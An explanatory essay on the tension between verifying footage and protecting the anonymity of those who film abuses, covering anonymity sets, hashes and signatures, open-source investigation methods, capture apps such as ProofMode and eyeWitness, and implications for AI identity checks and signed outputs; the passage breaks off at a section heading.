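# Verifiability and Anonymity in AI Accountability: Identity Checks, Agent Identity and Signed Outputs

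## What it means to verify something and to stay anonymous

Verifiability is the degree to which someone else can check a claim about where a file, message or action came from and whether anyone altered it. Anonymity means not being identifiable within a group of people who could have done the same thing. The two often conflict, because the simplest way to back up a claim is to attach a name to it. Demands for that kind of backing now apply to people who want access to artificial intelligence (AI) models, to AI agents that act on people's behalf, and to the pictures, sound and text that models produce. Human rights groups faced the conflict earlier, as did open-source investigators, who establish facts from publicly available material such as posted video and satellite images. Footage of abuse has to convince strangers, but the person who filmed it may go to prison if the wrong people learn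 their name.

In early February 2024, soldiers in the Indonesian province of Central Papua put a young Papuan man named Definus Kogoya into a drum of water with his hands tied behind him and beat him. Video of the beating spread through WhatsApp groups in March. The regional commander, Major General Izak Pangemanan, first told a local newspaper that "the video is the result of editing" (Silas, *Regional military commander claims Papua torture video fake, result of editing*, 2024). Three days later he apologised to all Papuans, and the military confirmed that it was holding 13 soldiers (BenarNews, *Indonesian military apologizes to Papuans, detains soldiers linked to tortured civilian*). Military police had questioned 42 soldiers from one battalion (Human Rights Watch, *Indonesian army apologizes after torture video goes viral*, 2024).

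None of the three reports names the person who filmed the video. Suppose he was a soldier in the battalion who wanted the beating to become public. He wants viewers to believe the video over the general's denial, and he wants the army never to learn that he made it.

### What a check can establish

People who ask whether a video is real may be asking about integrity, origin, authorship or entitlement. Integrity means that the file has not been altered since some known moment. Origin is the device or system that made it, such as a phone camera, an editing program or an image generator. Authorship is the person who made it. Entitlement is whether a person or software agent was allowed to act, for example whether a soldier had permission to film, a customer is old enough to buy, or a software agent may spend its owner's money.

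The general's remark about editing challenged the video's integrity and, in part, its origin. Good evidence that the file came straight off a phone and that nobody had changed it since would have answered him, even without the name of the person who filmed it. A name would also give a court someone to question about what happened before and after the clip, and someone to punish if the scene was staged. Entitlement would have mattered mainly to the army, which could accept every frame as genuine and still charge the soldier for filming.

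A file can pass all of these checks and still mislead. WITNESS (2020), an organisation that trains people to document abuses on video, describes an authentic clip of a person burning to death that people reposted with false captions placing it in Ivory Coast, South Sudan, Kenya and Burma. Confirming where and when a clip was filmed requires other evidence.

### Hidden from whom

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), the Internet Architecture Board's guidance for engineers, defines anonymity relative to an observer, because whom an observer can rule out depends on what they already know. For the Papuan video, a viewer in Jakarta could rule out almost no one, while an officer with the duty roster for the army post could rule out nearly everyone.

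Four kinds of observer matter most. The public sees whatever the filmer posts. The verifier, such as a newsroom or a website, checks a claim. The issuer, such as a passport office or a company that registers an app's users, vouches for people or devices. The state may be an issuer or verifier itself, and it can also force the others to hand over their records, which is called compelled disclosure.

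If our soldier posts once from a fresh account and nobody can pick him out, he is anonymous. If he posts several clips under one invented name, he is pseudonymous, meaning he acts under a stable name or key that is not openly tied to his legal identity. Viewers can come to trust the name because earlier clips proved reliable. But an investigator also learns more about him from each clip, so Cooper and colleagues rate a pseudonym as stronger the less its holder uses it and the fewer settings it appears in.

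He avoids that build-up if his actions have unlinkability, meaning that an observer cannot recognise two actions as coming from the same person. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, the standard reference for these terms, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) treat two messages as unlinkable when the observer's estimate of the chance that one person sent both stays close to one divided by the number of possible senders.

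Or he might tell one reporter who he is and ask her to keep it to herself. This is confidentiality, where one party knows and the others do not. It is often the most practical choice, because the reporter can ask follow-up questions and stake her own reputation on the answers. But it is weaker than anonymity in one respect, because someone can get his name from her files through a court order, theft or bribery.

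An identity system can hide a person from one observer and expose them to another. Cooper and colleagues list three protections that designers can build separately. The first lets a website confirm that a visitor is over 18 without learning their name or birth date. The second prevents two websites from discovering, by comparing records, that they served the same visitor. The third keeps the issuer of the credential from learning which websites the visitor used, which requires at a minimum that the issuer and website do not contact each other directly at the moment of access. A system with the first protection but not the third hides the visitor's name from the website but lets the issuer collect a browsing history.

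Pfitzmann and Hansen treat pseudonymity as the whole range between full anonymity and full accountability, and they describe two ways to hold an unnamed party accountable. The party can deposit money to cover future claims, or an "identity broker" can check the person's legal identity, sign a statement that it has done so, and agree to disclose the name under conditions fixed in advance. The second arrangement is a form of identity escrow, in which others must trust the broker instead of the person.

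### Counting who could have done it

Suppose the soldier signs his video with a tool that has 4,096 users, and an observer knows only that one of them signed it. Those 4,096 users are his anonymity set, the group of people who could be the source as far as the observer can tell. Researchers often measure such sets in bits, where each bit of information halves the group. Since 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12, the observer needs 12 bits to identify him.

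Learning a fact that holds for a fraction *p* of the group gives an observer −log₂(*p*) bits of identifying information, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains in a primer. If the observer learns the signer's region, and one user in 32 lives there, that gives the observer 5 bits. If the observer then learns the week of signing, and one in 16 of the region's users signed anything that week, that adds 4 bits.

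| What the observer knows | Who still fits | People left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone used the tool | everyone | 4,096 | 12 |
| The region as well | 1 in 32 | 128 | 7 |
| The week as well | 1 in 16 of those | 8 | 3 |

The subtraction works because the 1 in 16 is a share of the people in the region. Bits from separate facts add up only when the facts are independent. In the EFF example, someone who knows your birthday learns nothing from your star sign. If almost all of the region's users signed something in the week of a massacre, the observer would learn almost nothing from the week. If only our soldier did, the observer would learn all 7 remaining bits.

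A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify a person. The EFF calculates that about 33 bits of information are enough to single out anyone on Earth. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* reports the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, sex and date of birth together identified 87% of Americans, based on 1990 census data.

Being one of eight possible people protects someone from a curious viewer, but an army that has already questioned 42 soldiers over one video can easily question eight more. The eight are also not equally likely to be suspected. Suppose one of them has complained about beatings before, and investigators give him a probability of one half and split the other half evenly among the remaining seven. The group's entropy, or average uncertainty, falls only from 3 bits to about 2.4, but that man's own protection falls from 3 bits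 to 1. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the general point that adding more users to a system does nothing for such "likely suspects". A tool's total number of users is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is for the people most at risk.

Pfitzmann and Hansen assume an observer who forgets nothing, so the set of people who could have taken a given action can shrink over time but never grow. If the tool gains a million users next year, none of them could have signed this video, so the soldier is still one of eight.

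### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The technical methods for checking files use three building blocks. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, and changing one pixel gives a completely different one. If the soldier had published only the hash on the night of the beating, he could have released the video in March and shown that it was the file he had in February. The hash would not have shown whether anyone had staged the scene or edited the video before he published it.

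Even harmless changes to a file change its hash. Messaging apps often compress video when forwarding it, and the compressed copy's hash no longer matches the original's, however similar the two look. Blurring a bystander's face has the same effect. Gregory (2015), then programme director at WITNESS, described the options this leaves someone with footage on a phone. They can publish quickly with faces blurred, keep the original intact with its time and location data for trusted investigators, or try to do both with consumer tools that weren't designed for either need.

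Hashing works badly for hiding identities, though people sometimes suggest it for that too. For example, anyone can recover a hashed phone number by hashing every possible phone number and looking for the match.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer's software creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign, the software hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key. To check the signature, a verifier needs the file, the signature and the public key. A valid result means that whoever controls the private key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't identify that person. A public key that someone uses repeatedly is therefore a pseudonym, and anyone can link two videos signed with the same key. Using a new key for each video prevents this, but the signer loses the reputation attached to the earlier key.

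Signing the file puts our soldier at risk. If investigators search the eight phones and find the private key on his, the signature that helped convince viewers becomes strong evidence against him. They would have less evidence if the file were unsigned.

A public key alone does not show whom or what it belongs to. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that provides this information, for instance that the key belongs to a named journalist or to a camera of a certain make. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key inside it to check the signature on the file. How far the verifier can trust the statement depends on how carefully the issuer checked it and how well the issuer guards its own key.

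How much a certificate reveals about a camera's owner depends on what it contains and what records the issuer keeps. A certificate shared by a hundred thousand identical cameras leaves a large anonymity set, but one with a unique serial number works as a pseudonym for the camera, and the shop that sold the camera may have the buyer's name. Apps that sign footage as it is recorded have to decide how much their certificates will reveal about each user.

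### Three AI requirements and the people they affect

Three demands on AI involve the same trade-off. Identity checks for access to models follow the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks run on a customer's legal identity. Supporters want providers to keep out people who would use a model for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons, and to be able to trace those who get in. Agent identity is a credential that shows which AI agent is acting and, in some designs, on whose behalf. It is meant to let a website or business decide what to allow, and find someone answerable when an agent does damage. Signatures and watermarks (patterns hidden in the content itself) on model outputs are meant to help people tell synthetic material from camera footage. In the terms above, KYC checks establish authorship and use it to decide entitlement. Marks on outputs only need to establish origin, so they don't have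 to include a name. An agent credential may establish authorship or only origin, depending on whether it can be traced to a person.

Most users of AI lose little from such links. Vulnerable users are people who risk arrest, violence or the loss of a home if identified, and who cannot rely on the law for protection. In Rio de Janeiro, bystanders who filmed police violence had to flee their homes after others identified them, according to WITNESS. An Iranian court sentenced the photojournalist Yalda Moaiery to 15 years in prison in a case that centred on her pictures of wartime airstrikes, as Tabrizy reported in *Iranian photojournalist faces 15 years in prison over images, reporting* (2026). On 30 November 2026 rights groups said that Iran's Supreme Court had upheld a death sentence for a video blogger. She was accused of sending a photograph of a strike site to a news outlet abroad, according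 to Iran International's *Iranian blogger faces execution over alleged photo of missile strike* (2026). These people have ordinary uses for AI, such as translating a witness statement or blurring a face.

People who did not record the footage are also at risk. A detainee secretly recorded a video in a Cairo police station in November 2021, and the following January the Guardian published leaked footage of abused detainees. Egyptian officials called the footage fabricated the same day. Courts later sentenced the torture victims to terms of five years to life, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Egypt* (2022). Prosecutors had also charged three men and a woman, partly for supplying the phone and uploading the videos to YouTube, according to Human Rights Watch (2022).

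## How investigators verify video of abuses, and what each check exposes

Most footage of abuse reaches investigators as a copy, posted by someone who may not have filmed it. They look for the earliest version, examine who posted it, work out where and when it was filmed, and compare their findings with other evidence of the same event. Ella McPherson describes this routine in *Surmounting the Verification Barrier Between the Field of Professional Human Rights Fact-Finding* (2015), drawing on her fieldwork among human rights researchers. Each step can also reveal something about the person who filmed the video.

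### Finding the earliest copy

Investigators run still frames from a clip through a reverse image search to find matching pictures online. An older match can expose a false caption, like those that placed the burning video in four countries. Human rights workers say this kind of relabelling is by far the most common deception they meet, as McPherson reports in *Risk and the Pluralism of Digital Human Rights Fact-Finding and Advocacy*.

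A reverse image search can also catch editing. A source once sent a human rights worker a photo, supposedly of a detainee with a bruised face. It was an older picture whose colours someone had changed to create the bruises. A search that finds no match proves much less, because search engines don't cover private chats.

Tracing copies of a video back to the earliest one also helps identify who filmed it. Suppose investigators traced the Papuan torture video to a WhatsApp group with 30 members. That would narrow the people who might have shared it first from a whole battalion to 30, and if the investigators published the finding, the army would have it too.

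### Checking who posted it

Ideally the investigator then talks to the person who filmed the clip and asks what happened before and after it. McPherson's experts also advise checking that person's "digital footprint", meaning their posting history, followers, friends, employer or organisation, and location. They look at the account's age too, because people who post fakes often open a new account to do it.

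A famous hoax shows why investigators verify video. On 10 November 2014 a new YouTube account posted a video that appeared to show a Syrian boy rescuing a girl under sniper fire. Millions of people watched it, and the New York Post ran the story the next day. The BBC then discovered that a Norwegian director had shot it in Malta with child actors, on a set used for the films *Troy* and *Gladiator*.

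But a frightened witness would also open a new account, so the check that should have stopped the hoax counts against a careful witness. If the witness has a long history online, the investigator ends up with a file on their friends, workplace and home town, which is roughly what the police would want.

Even asking people for permission to use their pictures can put them in danger. According to WITNESS's *Ethical Wednesdays* (2015), a BBC journalist working on a photo gallery from Iran said that a request from the BBC "really raises a person's profile", and the BBC's Persian service advised using the pictures without asking. The people who posted the pictures then had no say in how the BBC used them.

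### Working out where the camera stood

Geolocation means matching what is visible in a clip to a place on the map. Investigators compare buildings, road signs and hills with satellite images and street photographs. Clothing, weapons and dialect can help them choose which region to search.

The match often gives the camera's position as well as the location of the event. If a minaret appears directly behind the corner of a school, the camera was on the line that runs through both. A second aligned pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. The horizon gives the camera's height, because on level ground it crosses every object in the picture at that height. If it crosses the third-floor windows of the building opposite, the person filming was also at third-floor height.

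Together these measurements may point to one window. If 500 people live on the street and four live in the flat behind that window, the observer has gained about 7 bits of identifying information. Someone who filmed from the middle of a large crowd reveals much less, since hundreds of people may have stood within the margin of error.

Activists teach each other to state the place and time aloud and to pan across the horizon for landmarks, because this makes footage easier to check. Doing so also records the filmer's voice and shows where they stood.

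### Working out when

A phone usually records the time, and sometimes the location, in a video's metadata, but many social media platforms remove this metadata during upload. The upload date can also mislead. YouTube dated videos by California time, so a clip posted in Damascus at 8 a.m. in summer carried the previous day's date. McPherson notes that this contributed to disputes over whether videos were genuine.

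Investigators can use shadows to estimate when a video was filmed. On flat ground, an object's height divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A 3-metre post with a 4-metre shadow gives an angle of about 37 degrees. Once investigators know the place and the date, they can look up when the sun was at that angle, which usually happens once in the morning and once in the afternoon. The direction of the shadow shows which of the two times is right. The sun's angle never changes by more than 15 degrees an hour, so a one-degree error moves the estimate by at least four minutes, and by much more around noon.

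If investigators know the hour but not the date, they can reverse the calculation, which usually gives two possible dates, one on each side of the solstice. Weather records may rule one of them out.

The public needs only a rough date to judge most footage. An exact time is useful mainly to people who can match it against other records. An officer with a duty roster, or a police force with a phone company's location data, can check who was at that spot then.

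### Comparing it with other evidence

Corroboration means checking the clip against evidence from other sources. Investigators synchronise several people's videos of the same event, compare them with satellite images, and ask specialists such as forensic pathologists whether the injuries match the account of what happened.

In January 2015 researchers at Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch compared satellite images of two towns in north-eastern Nigeria from 2 and 7 January. The images showed extensive fire damage but not who had lit the fires. The researchers matched them with eyewitness testimony that linked the damage to attacks by the armed group Boko Haram, so the whole claim didn't depend on any single witness.

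Corroboration is also the step most likely to protect a filmer. In 2017 Amnesty used refugees' photos and videos to challenge the official claim that soldiers had fired into the air during a shooting at an Australian detention centre in Papua New Guinea. Pictures of where bullets went can counter such a claim no matter who took them. But when investigators line up several videos of a crowd, one may show the person filming another video.

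### Keeping the file

Investigators save a post early, often before deciding whether it is genuine, since the user may delete it and platforms remove violent footage. They note the web address and time of collection, usually compute the file's hash, and log everyone who handles it. A court can use this log, called the chain of custody, to check whether anyone altered the file after collection.

The main manual for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its six phases, as listed in Andrea Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), are online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. The protocol also tells investigators to document every stage and to expect that a court may call them to testify about their methods.

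By the end of verification, the archive may contain the unblurred original, the uploader's profile, any messages with the filmer and notes on where the camera stood. Anyone who steals the archive or obtains it by court order gets the results of every earlier check.

A court does not always need the filmer's name. OHCHR notes that judges often admit documents by unknown authors if the side offering them can show clearly where they fit in the case. But according to openDemocracy's *A rights-based approach to technology*, an article about an app for recording evidence, bodies that investigate atrocities have never let people testify without identifying themselves to some authority. AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, likewise says in its summary of the Berkeley Protocol that sources are anonymous unless legal proceedings make disclosure necessary. An investigator may therefore be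 unable to keep a promise of permanent anonymity if the filmer is needed as a witness.

### What the Berkeley Protocol asks of investigators

The Protocol protects sources mainly by limiting what investigators collect. They should gather online material only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose and keep the amount proportionate. OHCHR prefers manual selection to bulk copying by software, partly because bulk collection leaves investigators unaware of what they hold. It also warns of a "mosaic effect", in which separate sets of data, each harmless or even anonymised, can identify someone once combined. Geolocation and shadow analysis similarly combine details that may reveal little on their own.

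The manual also covers the traces that investigators leave. They should assess the threats before they go online and use equipment that does not lead back to their organisation. AFCEA's summary adds that they should avoid predictable patterns and expect others to monitor them. These precautions also protect sources, because a government that notices a UN team repeatedly viewing one small account learns which account matters.

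Although platforms forbid invented identities, investigators may use them to search and monitor, but not to get into restricted groups or coax information out of someone. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* points out that journalists often can't disguise themselves at all. A reporter may therefore leave a more visible trail than a human rights researcher looking at the same account.

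On intellectual property, the Protocol advises getting permission from the person who made a video, since the uploader's permission usually isn't enough, and gives this as another reason to find the original source. If investigators don't have permission, it suggests reducing the legal risk by embedding a link to the original post or crediting the creator. Both suggestions are harmful to a filmer in danger, because the link leads viewers to the filmer's account and the credit publishes their name. The Protocol also says to credit people who take part in an investigation only when that is safe and they want it, and investigators would do well to apply that rule to filmers too.

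People who appear in a video may never have agreed to be filmed or to have the footage shared. WITNESS's *Field Notes* describes a video from Jamaica in which security guards beat a young man, presumed to be gay, while a crowd filmed through the windows. Local broadcasters blurred his face, but he still had to see the attack on national television. *Merging Responsibilities* (Koenig, Ghaly and Levine, 2024) describes an "ethics lag" in new fields of practice. It examines consent in online investigations of wartime sexual violence, where a mistake can be especially cruel.

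### A police killing in Rio de Janeiro

In late 2015 a resident of a Rio favela filmed the aftermath of a police shooting that killed a 17-year-old. In the video, officers fire a gun and plant it on the body. WITNESS uses the case to explain what can go wrong for someone who films without being seen or named.

The footage provided most of the proof, because viewers could watch the officers tamper with the scene. An editor still had to establish that the clip showed this death, in a country with thousands of extrajudicial killings each year. An editor can do that by matching the surroundings, the body and the date to the known case, without publishing anything about the source.

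The newspaper O Dia put an audio filter on its version of the video to disguise the filmer's voice, but the angle of the recording could still identify the filmer. The video brought the killing front-page coverage. According to later reports, the filmer had to leave the community under threat of violence.

The filter dealt with only one of the two clues. Cropping the picture might have hidden some of the surroundings, but a viewer has to see the officers, the gun and the body in relation to each other to understand what happened. The people most likely to retaliate had been there, so they could work out from the camera angle where the person filming must have been standing, without satellite maps or shadow calculations. Precautions that would work against a viewer in another city did little against them.

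### Punishment for filming and sending

Retaliation also happens where the courts work better than in Rio's favelas. Ramsey Orta filmed the chokehold that killed Eric Garner in New York in 2014, and regards his later legal troubles as revenge for publicising it. WITNESS reports that several others who shared videos of police abuse in the United States have said they regret doing so.

In Syria, uploaded footage helped the security forces find the people in it. Gregory quotes an activist called Rafeeq, who wrote in 2012 that government teams watched protest videos online. When a friend of his denied under torture that he had joined any rally, the interrogator played a video that clearly showed the friend's face.

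Iran has gone further and treated sending footage as a crime against the state. In July 2025 the authorities announced that they had summoned and arrested 98 "citizen-journalists" for contact with a Persian-language television channel in London, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Iran arrests 98 'citizen-journalists' for contact with UK-based outlet* (2025). During the 2026 war, official text messages warned that photographing air strike damage and sharing the pictures with media or online counted as "collaborating with the enemy". Amnesty International's *Iran* reviewed eight such messages, which also told people to inform on one another.

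Arrests followed. *IRAN*, a 2026 bulletin from Nessuno tocchi Caino, an Italian group that campaigns against the death penalty, reported 140 arrests on charges described as "sending images to foreign media and espionage". The authorities released a video of one detainee's forced confession. HRANA's *One Person Arrested on Espionage Charges in Robat Karim* reported that police in the city of Tabriz arrested ten people for allegedly sending foreign outlets pictures of impact sites and the locations of security forces, and that four of them faced espionage charges.

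Some cases have ended in execution. Officials accused Pourya Safvat of filming air defences from rooftops during the June 2025 war and sending the footage to Israeli intelligence and the broadcaster Iran International. Iran Human Rights' *Omid Behzad and Pourya Safvat Executed for Alleged Espionage for Israel* (2026) found no independent information about his case and counted at least fourteen executions on espionage charges that year.

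These accounts rest heavily on allegations by officials and state-aligned media. They show that Iran punishes people for sending footage, but they rarely include how the police found them. Dawn reported in March 2026 that the semi-official agency Tasnim had claimed four detainees had details of missile impacts stored on their phones. Phone searches and informers would explain many of the arrests even if no one had geolocated a video. An editor who removes every clue from a published clip therefore protects the filmer from only one way of being found.

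### Who gets believed

People who fear this kind of punishment have good reason to hide who they are. McPherson argues that the witnesses with the least protection are also the hardest for investigators to verify, and so the least likely to be heard.

She argues that researchers receive far more material than they can check, so they benefit from anything that makes a report easier to verify. She calls this a "verification subsidy", adapting the communication scholar Oscar Gandy's term for ways of making information easier for others to use. A witness provides one by stating the date on camera or by having years of ordinary posts under their own name. Poor, isolated or endangered people are less likely to have the technical knowledge and visible past this requires. If investigators with limited time choose the cases that are easier to verify, powerful witnesses get more access to justice than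 those who need it most.

In 2015 she put the last two steps as questions, asking whether these resources follow power and whether ease of checking decides what investigators use. Her later chapter is more definite and adds a "double bind", in which witnesses and human rights workers may get caught if they don't know about surveillance and may keep quiet if they do.

The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but she bases it on interviews and fieldwork and doesn't count how often investigators accept reports from named and unnamed sources. Syria Tracker, a project that maps reports from the Syrian war, published only 6% of what it collected, because it required other reports to confirm the time and place. Much of the rest may have been irrelevant or false, so we can't tell from this figure how many frightened but truthful people the project left out.

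Automated scoring could make the problem worse. TweetCred, a program academics built to rate the credibility of tweets, used 45 criteria, including the author's number of followers. If a large following raises the score, someone who opened an account yesterday to post one video starts at a disadvantage.

Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, argue that as verification became a profession, the power to verify moved from communities on the front line to institutions in the Global North. A neighbour may recognise a street and trust the person who filmed it. An analyst abroad lacks that knowledge and has to rely on landmarks, metadata and online history, so the filmer has to reveal more to be believed as much.

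In McPherson's account, some reports still get out because organisations that can speak safely pass them on for those that can't. Activists also learn, and one researcher told her in 2013 that Syrians had become better at recording who and where. Those details make their footage more useful to investigators, and to the security forces if they get hold of it.

### Publishing without pointing to the filmer

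The usual compromise is to keep the original with a few trusted people and publish an altered copy. The public then relies on the newsroom's word that the two match. The newsroom could also publish the original's hash as proof of what it holds. But if the filmer still has the original on their phone, police who seize the phone can compute the file's hash and match it to the published one.

Blurring protects people only if nobody can reconstruct the picture underneath. WITNESS tells editors to check voices, tattoos, clothing, number plates and metadata as well as faces, and warns that reposting a message can expose the account behind it. Amnesty blurred both victims and perpetrators in footage of killings by Nigerian soldiers. Blurring is a form of editing, so it can make authentic footage look suspicious. Gregory told Coda Story that people need a way to keep trusting an image after someone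 hides a face in it.

Editors can also describe how they checked a clip without revealing where it was filmed from. They might say that they matched three buildings to satellite images, but leave out the diagram that shows the camera's position. Outsiders then can't repeat the check from the published account, which is a drawback for human rights groups because they rely on detailed published methods to defend their findings. The omission also gives little protection if the full clip is online, because anyone with patience can geolocate it again. To hide the vantage point, an editor has to crop the picture, publish only a still from it, or withhold it.

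If there is enough other evidence, a publisher can leave a video's source unidentified. The Associated Press, in *Widespread arrests roil Iran weeks after security forces crushed protests* (2026), ran an image from a video of a protest in Tehran. The caption described the source only as an individual not employed by the agency and said the agency had obtained the video outside Iran. Many people filmed those protests, so the source could be any one of a large group.

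These checks work poorly when only one clip exists. If someone films a beating in a closed room, satellite images and weather records don't help, there is no second video to compare, and everyone who was in the room knows where the camera was. Investigators have only the filmer's account and the original file, so they need to know who the filmer is when that knowledge is most dangerous. They can limit the filmer's identity to one or two people and hope that nobody forces those people to reveal it. They can also describe the footage in words instead of publishing it, as the New York Times did with a video of a sexual assault in Cairo. Readers then have to trust the newspaper about what the video shows, and officials can deny the event without having to explain the pictures.

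## Signing footage when it is recorded

When only one person filmed an event, investigators depend heavily on that person's word. Capture apps reduce this dependence by collecting evidence about a recording while it is being made. The app logs the time, the place and nearby networks, hashes the file, signs the hash and the log together, and stores the bundle or sends it to someone.

WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that writes security software for phones, announced an early version called InformaCam in January 2012 and released it in late 2013. Working with the International Bar Association (IBA), they wanted to produce pictures that courts would accept as evidence, according to the Guardian Project's *Introducing InformaCam* (2012). InformaCam began as an add-on to ObscuraCam, an app the two groups had made for the opposite purpose of blurring faces and removing hidden data. On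 its *Secure SmartCam* page, WITNESS warned in 2013 that repressive governments find activists with the same information that journalists and judges use to verify a video.

### What the phone records

By December 2015 the two groups had turned InformaCam into an Android app called CameraV, which Hargrave (2015) announced in *New Mobile App 'CameraV' Helps Documenters Create Verifiable Media*. The Guardian Project describes each step in *CameraV app and the InformaCam System*.

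The first time someone uses the app, they pick a name, real or invented, and a password, then take six photos of dull surfaces such as a blank wall. Every camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise in its pictures, and the app works out the phone's pattern from these photos. The pattern can later show whether a picture came from that phone. The app also creates a signing key.

While the user films, the app logs the phone's position, direction, tilt and movement, the light level, the air pressure, the phone mast it is connected to, and the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices in range. It then hashes the picture, adds the log and signs the bundle. Someone filming in rural Kenya without a data connection can text the hash to a server and upload the video a week later. If the video matches the hash, nobody edited the file during that week.

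A sample bundle from December 2013 locates a photo taken in the Boston area to within about 32 metres and lists the names and hardware addresses of nearby Wi-Fi networks. It also gives the air pressure, from which the app calculated an altitude of 49 metres. Those figures imply that pressure drops by about 0.12 hectopascals per metre, or roughly 0.36 per storey. Someone with a pressure reading from the street at the same moment could estimate which floor the user was on without looking at the picture.

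The designers hashed the addresses of nearby Bluetooth devices to give bystanders some privacy. But hashing protects these addresses little better than it protects phone numbers, because someone who guesses a device's manufacturer has only about 17 million possible addresses to try.

The noise pattern also weakens the protection an invented name gives. A user can replace a signing key at any time, but the sensor's pattern lasts as long as the phone. A server that holds the pattern could link all uploads from that phone, whatever names the user gave.

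### From a special app to a background setting

CameraV helped only people who remembered to open it in a crisis, and its data format was hard for other groups to adopt. The Guardian Project replaced it in 2017 with ProofMode, which runs behind the phone's ordinary camera. n8fr8 (2017), in *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”*, explained that people could install it and forget about it until they realised something they had filmed might be evidence. The app creates its own key without asking for a name or account. For each picture it computes a SHA-256 hash, writes the sensor readings to a separate file, and signs both. It records location only if the user has switched on the phone's location service.

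A newsroom that receives these files can check that nobody has changed them since they were signed with a particular key. But no issuer vouches for the key, and the user controls the phone and the app. A forger could make a key with free software and use it to put a valid signature on invented sensor readings. Outsiders could study such weaknesses because the code is public, and one blogger did so within weeks of the launch, according to WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019).

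ProofMode has added checks that make forgery harder. It can register a file's hash with outside notaries, which shows that the file existed by that time. It also records whether the phone's operating system matches a certified model. Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication* describes a version of the messaging app Signal with these functions built in, so that a witness can take, sign and send a photograph in one app.

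### An organisation that vouches, and an app that hides

The IBA released its own app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. It collects much the same data, but the user uploads the recording to a server that the eyeWitness organisation controls. Staff can check any later version against this master copy. The app then strips the hidden data from the copy on the phone, so a user who posts that copy can't accidentally reveal a location, according to *eyeWitness app launches to verify atrocity crimes*.

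In court, eyeWitness staff can take over part of the filmer's role by showing that the hashes match, supplying an affidavit and testifying. Raquel Vazquez Llorente, a legal adviser at the organisation, compared this to security cameras, where it doesn't matter who pressed the button. Most users belong to local groups and record under aliases, so eyeWitness doesn't know who they are.

She also told WITNESS that the app collects no identifiable information, which goes too far. The server holds a time and place for every upload, and anyone who obtained those records could compare them with a local group's travel diary. Users must also trust the organisation's choice of partners. Gallina, Romy and Gkioni report in *A Journey through the Many Faces of Accountability* that Ukraine's prosecutor general has access to footage from the app under an agreement with the IBA. This agreement suits a Ukrainian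 filming damage from a Russian missile, but our Papuan soldier would not want the IBA to make a similar one with Indonesia.

Tella, an Android app for activists and journalists, builds on ProofMode's code. It encrypts recordings and hides them from the ordinary gallery, mainly to protect users if their phones are searched. An earlier version also added data to pictures taken with the phone's normal camera, but stored that data unencrypted. The developers removed this function after partner groups objected, so users who opened the normal camera by mistake in a hurry got no added data. Human rights advocates in Yemen turned off data collection completely because they feared the data would identify them.

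| App | What a court or newsroom can check | What the operator knows | What a seized phone shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CameraV | File and readings unchanged since signing; match with one camera | The chosen name and whatever the user uploads | Encrypted files behind a password |
| ProofMode | File and readings unchanged since one key signed them | Nothing, unless the user shares or registers a file | Original pictures, readings and the signing key |
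| eyeWitness | Match with the master copy; staff evidence on time, place and custody | Time and place of every upload, often with only an alias | A disguised app with a hidden gallery; no hidden data in uploaded copies |
| Tella | As for ProofMode if data capture is on, otherwise only the file | Nothing, unless a group collects files centrally | A disguised app with encrypted files |

WITNESS found that someone who digs a little can detect these disguised apps fairly easily, and an interrogator can demand the password. Both eyeWitness and Tella offer quick deletion. Videos already uploaded from eyeWitness survive it, but a Tella user who deletes a video before sending it loses the evidence.

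### A trial in the Congo

In 2012, fighters from a Rwandan rebel militia attacked two villages in South Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, killing and torturing people and burning buildings. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* recounts that a lawyer working on the case went to the villages in July 2017 and documented mass graves. His side used eyeWitness so that it could later show where and when it had filmed. In September 2018, a military court gave two of the militia's commanders life sentences for crimes against humanity.

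The judges could not visit the graves for security reasons, so the video helped them see how large the graves were, according to *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019). The app's data supported the claim that the video was filmed at that place on that date and had not been altered since. The data could not show who was buried there, who had killed them five years earlier, or who had given the orders, so prosecutors needed testimony and other evidence. In TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019), Wendy Betts, who directed eyeWitness, said that such footage "cannot stand alone in a trial".

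It is also unclear how much the video contributed to the verdict. The full written judgment was still unavailable when *Mass atrocities?*, an article on war crimes apps, appeared the following year. The trial was an easy test for anonymity because the people filming were lawyers who had no need to hide their role.

TRIAL International and WITNESS, two of the groups that helped the victims' lawyers, had also trained judges to recognise authentic digital images. The defence needs that knowledge too. In Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*, lawyers who took part in the case argue that a fair trial depends on who can question the evidence an app produces. They say a party may ask for documents explaining how the software works, and that a refusal could make the evidence inadmissible. This matters for eyeWitness because its code is not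 public.

Someone who wants to deceive a court can also get a genuine signature on misleading footage by staging a scene with actors, feeding the phone a false GPS signal, or filming a screen that is playing a fake. Developers are working on ways to detect filmed screens, but WITNESS still counted the technique as an active threat in 2019.

### Why witnesses may want to sign

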